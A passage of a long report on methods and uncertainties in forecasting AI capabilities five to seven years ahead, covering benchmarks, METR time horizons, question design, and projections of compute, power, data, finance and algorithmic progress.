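# Forecasting AI capabilities five to seven years ahead: methods and uncertainties

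## What is being forecast, and the ideas a reader needs

An AI capability forecast estimates what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a certain date. A complete forecast names a task or measure, a date and a probability. For example, it might give a 60% chance that by December 2032 some AI system can turn a written specification for accounting software into a working program without human help. People have forecast AI capabilities since the 1950s, for decades mostly informally or by comparing the speed of computers with guesses about the brain. Forecasters now have more evidence, especially records of how much computation is used to train models and how those models score on tests. This report looks five to seven years ahead from December 2026, to the period from late 2031 to late 2033.

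### Capability, adoption, effect and risk

Much disagreement about the future of AI comes from people predicting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review published by the American research organisation RAND, separates three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when the capability reaches widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist could be right that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) will exist by 2030, and an economist could also be right that there will be no major labour impact until 2045.

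The delay between stages ranges from months to decades. American factories needed two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a diagnostic system that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely. Skill at one kind of forecast also doesn't guarantee skill at another. In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI assessed predictions about 2025 and found that forecasters had been mostly right about test scores but had mixed results on real-world impacts (listed in *The future of AI*).

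Risk is another step removed from capability. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen matters to a security planner from the day it exists, but the danger it adds also depends on who can use it, its safeguards and the practical obstacles an attacker still faces. A capability forecast is therefore only one input to estimates of adoption, economic effect and risk.

### How developers make a model and improve it

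Today's leading models are neural networks. A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as text into an output. In *pretraining*, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

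*Reinforcement learning* usually comes next. The model produces answers, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so it is easy to give the model a lot of practice. This matters to forecasters because skills with checkable answers may improve faster than other skills.

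Developers can also use more computation while the model is running, known as *inference compute*. Since September 2024 they have released *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a single model did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more computation per question. Developers can also wrap a model in software that lets it browse the web, run code, keep notes and work through many steps towards a goal. This combination is called an *agent*. The same weights can therefore perform differently depending on the model's tools and the computation it is given, so a careful forecast specifies both.

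### The working vocabulary

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. 100,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second would take about 29 days to perform that many.

*Algorithmic progress* means better methods that reach the same result with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a result that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as a likely example, because OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores higher on a range of tests. Forecasters often multiply training compute by the efficiency gain since some reference year and call the product *effective compute*. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute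 grows fifteenfold.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known, MMLU, covers 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, against roughly 90% for human experts. Leading models then bunched in the high 80s and the test stopped separating them, which is *saturation*. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a saturated benchmark as one whose top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest performance observed. To measure how tightly the top models cluster, they use an index:

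S = exp[−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the statistical noise in the gap between them. Suppose those scores are 92% and 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. To calculate the noise, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 100, so that very large tests don't dominate the comparison. The noise is then about 4 percentage points, twice the gap, and S is about 0.78, which they class as high saturation. If the fifth model had scored 80%, S would be about 0.002.

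*Trend extrapolation* means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. If the largest training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP and growth stays at fivefold a year, the extrapolated figure two years later is 2.5 × 10²⁷. The risk is in assuming that whatever drove the past growth will continue.

The *median* of a forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A median date can mislead because it doesn't show how likely an earlier arrival is. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, put the median arrival of AGI or similarly transformative AI around 2043, but also gave about a 28% chance of arrival by 2030, which anyone planning for the early 2030s would need to know.

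A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability. An 80% interval of 40 to 90 for a test score in 2032 usually leaves a 10% chance of a score below 40 and a 10% chance of one above 90. If a forecaster's 80% intervals are well calibrated, about eight outcomes in ten fall inside them. Intervals can also describe uncertainty about the present. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, a score of 162 on its capability index (a single scale estimated from many benchmarks), with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. That interval covers only the uncertainty in measuring a model that already exists, so one for the best model of 2032 has to be much wider.

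### Why five to seven years is a range of its own

A forecast for next year is partly about systems already in development, while a forecast for 2032 is about models that almost certainly nobody has started to train. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 29 months later, in August 2025. At that pace, five to seven years would span two to nearly three generations. Record-setting releases are much more frequent. Epoch AI lists 13 among reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026. If computing power on chips keeps doubling about every two years, the historical trend known as Moore's law, it will also grow roughly six- to elevenfold in five to seven years.

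The forecast period also begins around 2030, and Bengio and colleagues judge exponential growth in compute, data and algorithmic techniques technically feasible only until about then. After that, some experts expect data, chips, capital and energy to become harder to obtain at the necessary scale, though researchers may find ways around the shortage.

Benchmarks can also saturate, meaning that they no longer separate the best models. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the rise with age was not statistically significant. The exact counts deserve little weight because they depend on how saturation is calculated. When the researchers used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed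 in the same saturation category, although the ranking barely changed. The sample also probably understates saturation among old benchmarks, since it required up-to-date leaderboards and so tended to exclude abandoned tests. A forecaster who picks a popular test today should expect roughly even odds, or worse, that it can still separate the best models in 2032.

Most important, there is time for a new training method to appear and spread, as happened recently with reasoning models. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, the following January, and Bengio and colleagues described such systems as mainstream in February 2026. The best non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while the best reasoning models have improved by 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. Extending the slower trend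 from that score for two years gives 142, about 20 points below Claude Fable 5's actual score.

It is less clear how general that change was. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, a one-off jump with reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep fit best. Those three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data. One episode isn't enough to estimate how often such shifts happen, but it shows that one can arrive and become dominant well within five years.

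All of this makes the assumed rate of growth matter more than almost anything else in the forecast. A quantity with a doubling time of *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12*t*/*d*) in *t* years:

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 2 | 32 | 128 |
| 6 months | 4 | 1,024 | 16,384 |

After one year the two assumptions differ by a factor of two, which a forecaster could easily shrug off. After seven years they differ by a factor of 128. Real estimates leave this much room. Bengio and colleagues put past gains in algorithmic efficiency at between two- and sixfold a year, which compounds over five years to anything from 32-fold to nearly 7,800-fold. (A thousandfold rise in an input does not mean a thousandfold rise in ability, and converting one into the other is a separate problem.)

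### The families of method

In *input-based models*, the forecaster projects compute, money and algorithmic progress, then estimates how much of them a given capability requires. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model based its requirements on brains and evolution. Its median for transformative AI, meaning AI with very large economic or social effects, was around 2050, and her 2022 update moved that to about 2040. Epoch AI's Direct Approach instead uses scaling laws, which are fitted formulas linking a model's error to its size, data and compute. Its median is around 2033. Newer data explains part of the difference, but the choice of requirement matters a great deal. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity alone vary by orders of magnitude.

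Forecasters who use *measured trends* extrapolate benchmark scores, capability indexes, or the length of task that AI systems can complete, without estimating what a capability requires. The main advantage of this method is that it rests on observed performance. But it assumes that the trend will continue, and flaws in the tests can distort the forecast, as can developers' habit of tuning models to whatever the tests reward.

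Some abilities have no trend line yet. A forecaster can instead study the *research pipeline*, meaning what laboratories are trying, what works in small experiments and what still blocks wider use. Learning from experience on the job is a good candidate for this method. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that frontier models, the most capable at the time, showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of the same board game. Extending that flat line to 2032 would predict this ability poorly if one of the current research efforts on it succeeds. The method is limited because most promising ideas fail and companies keep many of the best ones secret.

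*Judgment* covers expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets. People can weigh evidence that no formula captures, but their answers can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. A good record on precise, short-term questions also may not carry over to vague, long-term ones.

*Scenarios* describe several possible futures in detail, but don't necessarily include a probability for each. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has developed four for 2030. In the slowest, progress stalls and AI remains quick but unreliable at tasks that take people hours. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people across cognitive work. The OECD considers all four plausible. They are useful for testing a plan, but not much help to someone who needs to know how likely each future is.

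### What the April 2026 review found missing

Sarma and colleagues identify five main gaps in AGI forecasting. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it has not arrived. Benchmarks stop being informative faster than researchers replace them. Small teams build the influential forecasting models, and outsiders have not systematically replicated or stress-tested them. Models of how a capability spreads through the economy lack validated parameters. Finally, no real-time indicators give early warning of a sudden gain in capability, partly because private companies hold the most informative data, such as the share of AI research that AI carries out.

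The review also grades the available signals for robustness, based on how consistent and independent each one is. This is less valuable than a record of accurate prediction. It rates compute trends, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates high, the continuation of scaling laws medium, and specific arrival dates and economic forecasts low. The review is a broad synthesis and does not claim to be systematic. Language models wrote most of its first draft, and the human authors directed, checked and revised the work.

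Its criticisms apply unevenly to capability forecasts. The lack of a model of how AI spreads through the economy matters much less when predicting only what AI will be able to do. The lack of a track record can also be partly fixed. A forecaster can choose a target precise enough to be judged in 2032 and, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, make predictions along the way about milestones 6 to 24 months off. Those predictions can be scored long before the main forecast comes due, although nobody yet knows how well accuracy at two years predicts accuracy at seven.

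## Choosing a target and a measure that will last

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave AI about a 20% chance of being able, by the end of the year, to write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August AI agents had answered more than a dozen open questions, proof-checking software had verified the results, and Cotra decided that AI had reached the milestone. Several people disagreed because they doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra accepted that the wording was ambiguous, though she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics and felt that AI had met the milestone in spirit. The ambiguity became a problem within seven months, and a forecast about 2032 has to stay clear for much longer.

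### Writing a question that has an answer

"Will AI do scientific research by 2032?" is even vaguer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a large forecasting website, recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant say definitively whether the event happened? Here a clairvoyant would see AI doing some parts of research and failing at others, and would have to ask what the question meant. Seven decisions make it answerable:

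1. Capability. Research includes choosing problems, proving theorems, running experiments and writing up results. Narrow it to one job, such as turning a research question in computational biology into a finished paper, using public data.
2. Threshold. A paper counts if at least two of three expert referees would accept it for a named journal.
3. Reliability. Succeeding once in a thousand attempts is very different from succeeding every other time. Require 20 acceptable papers from 40 questions, with one attempt at each.
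4. Budget. In her January forecasts for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra assumed, where it mattered, that the AI could spend about as much on computation as a person would charge for the task. A limit of $20,000 a paper, in 2026 dollars, makes that explicit.
5. Human help. Nobody assists after the system receives the question.
6. Date. "By 2032" could mean the start or the end of the year. Say that the system must exist before 1 January 2033, and allow six more months for testing.
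7. Resolution rule. A named institute runs the trial on unpublished questions. It mixes in papers by human scientists, so that referees don't know which are which, and a named substitute takes over if the institute closes.

The question now reads:

> Before 1 January 2033, will an AI system be able to turn at least 20 of 40 unpublished research questions in computational biology into papers acceptable to a named journal, with one attempt at each, no human help and a budget of $20,000 per paper?

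The exact numbers are a matter of judgment, but luck can strongly affect the result of a small trial. If the bar is 50%, a system that would succeed on 40% of such questions in the long run still has about a 13% chance of passing a 40-question trial. With 400 questions, its chance of passing falls below one in 10,000, but the trial could cost $8 million.

Even simple wording can prove ambiguous five years later. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet made in 2016 on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal products for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

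A question can also be clear and still measure the wrong thing. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, gives the example of predicting when an AI will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level. Few people were working on it, so the answer depended mostly on whether anyone with money and skill would try. The biology question has the same weakness if it resolves "no" whenever nobody pays for the trial. A panel chosen in advance could instead decide, from published evidence, whether any system would have passed.

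That gives the panel some discretion, which detailed rules are supposed to remove. *Systematizing Epistemics* presents this as a choice between specifying the details up front and stating general principles, with a procedure for working out the details later. For a six-year forecast, it makes sense to do both by fixing the numbers now and writing down the purpose of the question to guide the panel when something unexpected happens.

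Precise questions can also introduce bias. Cotra chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and she points out that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. So a "yes" on the biology question would be weak evidence that AI can choose a good research problem or run a laboratory for a year. Metaculus recommends breaking a broad question into several specific ones, and some of those should cover the messier parts of the job. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, reviewers also check that a headline claims neither more nor less than the criteria. For the biology question, that would allow "AI can write acceptable computational biology papers" but not "AI can do science".

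### Which measures will still work in 2032

The biology trial relies on expert verdicts. They can last a long time, but they are expensive and have little history to extrapolate from. The alternatives have different weaknesses:

| Measure | How long it is likely to last | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | Often only a few years | Skills outside the test and progress beyond its ceiling |
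| Capability index | Longer, if its maintainers keep adding harder tests | Which particular tasks a model can do |
| Task length | As long as testers can find and time longer tasks | Work unlike the test tasks, and reliability above the chosen rate |
| Share of paid jobs | Many years, if the set of jobs stays fixed | Work that people don't sell as separate jobs |
| Expert verdict | As long as qualified judges apply the same standard | Abilities that judges can't see in the finished work |

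Keeping a benchmark's questions secret may not extend its life. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, although their sample included only four private tests, too few to settle the matter. They also found that larger tests were less saturated, though this follows partly from how their index allows for noise. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. These design choices might keep a benchmark useful for a few more years, but I wouldn't base a 2032 forecast on a single benchmark.

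Task length has no natural ceiling, but the tests that measure it do. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of tasks that the model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, describes an expansion from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks lasting eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded set as nearly saturated.

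Paid jobs are closer to what most people care about, but the market changes as AI improves. If customers stop hiring people for jobs that AI does cheaply, those jobs disappear from the sample and the remaining ones are harder. AI's success rate could then stay flat while its ability rises. Keeping a fixed set of jobs from 2026 solves this but leaves out new kinds of work.

For a target in the early 2030s, having experts judge performance on a fixed kind of task is probably the safest way to decide what happened. An index or time horizon is more useful for estimating when the target will be reached, because both have years of past measurements.

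### What a test score depends on

Those past measurements are less uniform than they look on a graph. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, expresses a model's score, in slightly simplified form, as:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's underlying ability, *p* is the protocol (the prompts, tools and surrounding software), *r* is the computing budget, *j* is the judge and ε is random error. The function *h* is specific to one version of one benchmark. A forecaster usually wants to extrapolate θ, but a change in any other term can also affect the score.

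METR's switch to new testing software in January shows how this can happen. On the old task set, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the previous software and 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of the difference was noise, but when METR compared scores task by task, two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. Unless a dated forecast specifies the testing protocol, new software alone could push a model over the threshold.

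Costa then audited the public evidence available on 12 August 2026 for 62 AI systems. Of these, 27 were closed and 35 were open-weight, meaning anyone could download their weights. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the open-weight systems had a time horizon, and 19 of the closed ones, including all those released in 2026, had no compute estimate.

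This is a serious problem for a forecaster who projects compute to 2032 and then converts it into a time horizon. The conversion is based on seven systems and leaves out the newest closed models. It also can't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or more computation per task. A forecast that extends the trend in time horizons by release date avoids the problem because it doesn't need compute figures.

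Most of the evidence also comes from one organization, METR, which accounts for 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in the audit (73.2%). Costa calculates that the findings are as concentrated as if they came equally from only 1.85 sources. If METR misjudged how long its tasks take people, many of the findings would be wrong together, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will make the error bars too narrow.

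Costa selected the 62 systems partly for an attempted analysis of compute and capability, however, so the 73% figure doesn't represent all AI systems or evaluations. The audit also includes METR horizons at both 50% and 80% reliability for 26 systems, which apparently accounts for all of METR's 52 findings. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to about 58%. Even at that share, a second, independent programme of long-task measurements would be very valuable.

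### When the test changes version

Any measure that lasts until 2032 will probably go through several versions. To connect two of them, researchers run the same models on both and fit a line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score)

The function *g* converts the scores to a chosen scale, such as a logarithmic one. If β is 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount on that scale. On a logarithmic scale, this multiplies every time horizon by the same number, which leaves the doubling time unchanged.

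Costa compared METR's original time horizons with version 1.1 for seven models and got a β of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the original version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Over five years, the first doubling time gives roughly 2,100-fold growth and the second roughly 15,700-fold.

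Much of the difference comes from old models. In METR's January results, a line fitted to the seven models measured on both versions of the test has a slope of about 1.26. The slope falls to 1.03 without two early versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell by 35% and 57%. This suggests that the new test steepened the trend largely by lowering its starting point, though five models are too few to establish that the two tests agree at the frontier. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

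Forecasters change their dates in response. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One member's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group listed the switch to version 1.1 first among its reasons. New model results also contributed, so the effect of the switch alone is unclear. Changes in the analysis can also shift the measured horizons, even with the same tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

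A small comparison can easily miss a change of this kind. Costa estimates that six or seven shared models give an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores. Old models also become hard to test. METR re-estimated only 14 of its original 33, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. A forecaster who names a test for 2032 should also name the version and say how to convert the result if only a later version is available.

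The choice of scale can matter even more than the number of models. When Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.976 using log-odds, 1.312 using percentages and 1.984 using logarithms. The two tests differ in content, so this isn't a clean comparison of versions, but it shows that the same models can seem to spread out or not depending on the scale.

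### Does any scale have equal units?

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that this problem affects every measure of AI capability. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that equal steps on an AI test represent equal gains in ability. The tests can usually rank models, but they can't measure how far apart the models are.

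If a model improves from 10% to 20% on a test of scientific discovery and from 98% to 99% on a test of controlling an aircraft, either gain could matter more. A capability index doesn't solve this problem, because its units depend on an assumed curve relating ability to scores. On the usual curve, a rise from 27% to 50% is a gain of one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% is a gain of two. Other curves fit AI benchmark data about equally well and would space the models somewhat differently.

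Time horizons have a natural unit, minutes, but it gives strange results as a measure of ability. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined, yet it was only about 1.3 doublings, which looks much more ordinary. Lewis suggests that the trend may be exponential partly because people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them.

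This matters for the apparent acceleration around 2024, which both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons show. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new reasoning models were strong. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. METR's test similarly combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up when models reached them.

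Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration could have produced the same pattern. Still, two measures that share a flaw can't be used to confirm each other. If the trend was faster partly because of the choice of tests, it could slow when benchmark designers turn to other skills, even if AI keeps improving at the same rate.

The best reply is that many forecasts don't need equal units. If the target is a time horizon of 64 hours on a named version of METR's test, a model reaches it on the same day whether we measure the horizon in hours, in logarithms or on any other scale that preserves order. Lewis accepts that extrapolating a measure to a fixed threshold is "fine in itself".

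However, the scale does affect the prediction. If the horizon was 4 hours a year ago and is 8 hours now, steady doubling reaches 64 hours in three years, while adding 4 hours a year takes 14 years. Forecasters can choose between them by checking which would have predicted past results better, without knowing the true units of intelligence. One reader who commented on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the essay's full title, makes a similar point about engineering, where people use imperfect measurements to predict the outcomes they need and keep checking whether the predictions work.

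I think this reply works for thresholds on the scale itself, but it doesn't answer Lewis's harder objection that somebody still has to say what the threshold means. Lewis notes that the AI Futures Project has extrapolated the 80% time horizon to values between roughly 3 and 125 years. That range spans only 5.4 doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every 131 days, so a forecast can still be useful when the threshold is that uncertain. But it fails if the test omits something essential to the job, because then no time horizon, however long, would show that AI can do the job.

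## Projecting compute, money, power, data and algorithms

A forecaster can extrapolate test scores without knowing what produced them, but the trend may not hold if the inputs behind it run short. Training compute has the longest record of these inputs. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's figures, reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of roughly fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from four to six.

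The highest compute estimate so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A projection would naturally start from this estimate, which is already well below the trend. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the record less than doubled in 14 months. At the trend rate of 4.3-fold a year, it would have risen more than fivefold. The real slowdown may be smaller, because about half of notable models have no compute figure and many of those are the newest leading models.

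### The parts of a training run

A run's compute depends on how many chips work on it, how fast they are and how long they run:

C = N × p × u × T

Here *N* is the number of chips, *p* is the peak speed of each, *u* is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. For example, the New Carlisle data centre that Amazon and Anthropic share has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the site could match GPT-6 Astra's training compute in about 39 days.

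Two other ways to get *N* are to divide the hardware budget by the price of a chip and to multiply the world's stock of AI chips by the share that one run uses. All three methods are worth using, because a number of chips that seems reasonable can turn out to cost more than anyone will pay.

| Factor | Recent growth per year | What limits it first |
|---|---:|---|
| Cost of training one frontier model | 2.5-fold | Revenue and investors' willingness to pay |
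| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3-fold | Supply of memory chips now, physics much later |
| Chips in the leading cluster | About 1.5-fold | Electric power and memory chips |
| Length of a run | 1.26- to 1.5-fold | Competition from runs that start later |
| Share of the world's AI chips in one run | Little change | Everyone else who needs chips |

Most of these rates come from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025). The rate for chip numbers is a rough inference from the 200,000 or so chips in xAI's Colossus 1 in early 2025 and the 2 million that Epoch AI extrapolates for June 2030, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The rows overlap, so multiplying all the rates together would count some of the growth twice.

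Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in training compute to run out. If a run takes too long, a rival can start later with better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. Epoch AI found that many runs already exceed 100 days and expects run length to grow more slowly, by 10–20% a year, through 2030. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow 3- to 3.6-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold.

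The price of computing power varies widely between buyers. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the last quarter of 2025. At the average improvement rate of 1.3-fold a year, a gain that large would take nearly seven years.

The share of the world's AI chips that a single training run uses is the easiest factor to overlook, and it matters a great deal by 2032. The largest runs of 2025 used about 2.5% of installed AI computing power while they were operating. The installed stock has since grown faster than the record run, so GPT-6 Astra probably needed nearer 1.5%, if its training took about as long. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and the stock grows 2.6-fold, its latest measured rate, a single run would occupy about 20% of the world's AI chips by September 2032. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI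 together used 20–30% of the world's AI chips for all their work, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings. Fourfold growth could last until 2032 only if one company took an extraordinary share of the chips or chip production sped up.

### Two studies that stop at 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, given possible limits on electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency (the unavoidable delays as chips exchange results during training). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would be technically feasible by 2030. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

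*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, covers more inputs with a simpler method. Epoch AI measured each input's recent growth rate, looked for reasons it might change, and assumed it would continue if none seemed convincing. The main evidence for this method is that the trend up to 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well. However, this is only one test, and it covers four years in which money was plentiful.

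The resulting projection is a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, on a cluster that costs more than $100 billion. Epoch AI also describes this as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, which is correct only if those models used about 10²⁶ FLOP. It is 200 times the compute of Grok 4. Forecasters who use the projection should therefore cite the absolute number. The compute of the largest run would have to grow only about threefold a year from GPT-6 Astra to reach 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030.

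**Power.** The power that frontier training runs draw has grown 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030 and about 44 by 2032. A slightly earlier forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, gives 4 to 16 gigawatts for 2030. For comparison, all the AI chips in the world drew tens of gigawatts in July 2026, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the 2025 study, suggests spreading a run over several sites and building solar farms with batteries or gas plants off the grid. It considers power unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and the problem solvable after that.

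**Data.** Training datasets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. The stock of public text written by people is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens (words or pieces of words), and frontier developers could exhaust it before 2030. Images, video and audio might expand the total tenfold or more, but a tenfold increase would cover only 2.3 years of growth at that rate. Data that models generate themselves is more promising. DeepSeek seems to have trained R1's reasoning on tens of millions of tokens of human data, from which the model produced trillions more. This method works best for skills with checkable answers, so a shortage of data could slow progress in other skills much more.

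**Latency.** *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) puts the first serious slowdown at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well below both projections for 2030. Chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, and in a large enough run these exchanges delay the computation. Developers may be able to raise this limit by processing more examples between exchanges. A harder limit, the "latency wall", lies at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. At fourfold growth, the largest run would reach the lower limit around the end of 2028, so forecasters should know within a few years whether developers have found a way past it.

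The case for continued growth is weakest for money. Epoch AI points out that AI companies' revenue has recently grown two- to threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if that continued. But revenue growth depends on better models, which depend on the investment that the revenue is supposed to justify. The companies' spending plans supported the trend only until about 2028, several years before the forecast period.

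### Chip sales and finance in late 2026

Chip sales offer a partial check on these projections. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

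These figures cover new chips, not the total stock. If sales grow at a steady rate, growth in the stock will gradually settle at the same rate, and this seems to be happening. The stock tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. That is slower than before but still slightly faster than the 2.3-fold growth assumed in *AI in 2030*.

The capacity to run AI agents grew much faster, 4.6-fold in the same year, because newer chips are especially good at this kind of work. This growth matters for capability as well as sales, because agents can spend more computation on each task and reinforcement learning involves running a model a huge number of times. However, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. *AI in 2030* predicted that serving customers would not take computing power away from training, partly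 because companies had historically split it fairly evenly between the two. A long shortage would test that prediction, since a chip can't train the next model and serve paying customers at the same time.

Finance is the more immediate concern. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The five held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Once their spending exceeds their operating cash, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026 as investors worried about financing and the returns on this spending.

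If share prices fell, data centres would keep their existing chips, and companies have already ordered many of the chips and buildings for the next year or two. Tighter finance would therefore mainly affect clusters from 2029 onwards. If spending on the largest run stopped growing, better chips alone would raise its compute 1.3-fold a year, or not quite fivefold in six years. A company could raise compute further by giving one run a larger share of its existing chips. There is plenty of room for this, since the largest run uses around 1.5% of the world's stock.

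### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is harder to project because nobody can measure it directly. The usual method is to compare models from different years that perform equally well. If a 2024 model needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score and a 2026 model needed 10²⁴, efficiency improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead work backwards from METR's time horizons:

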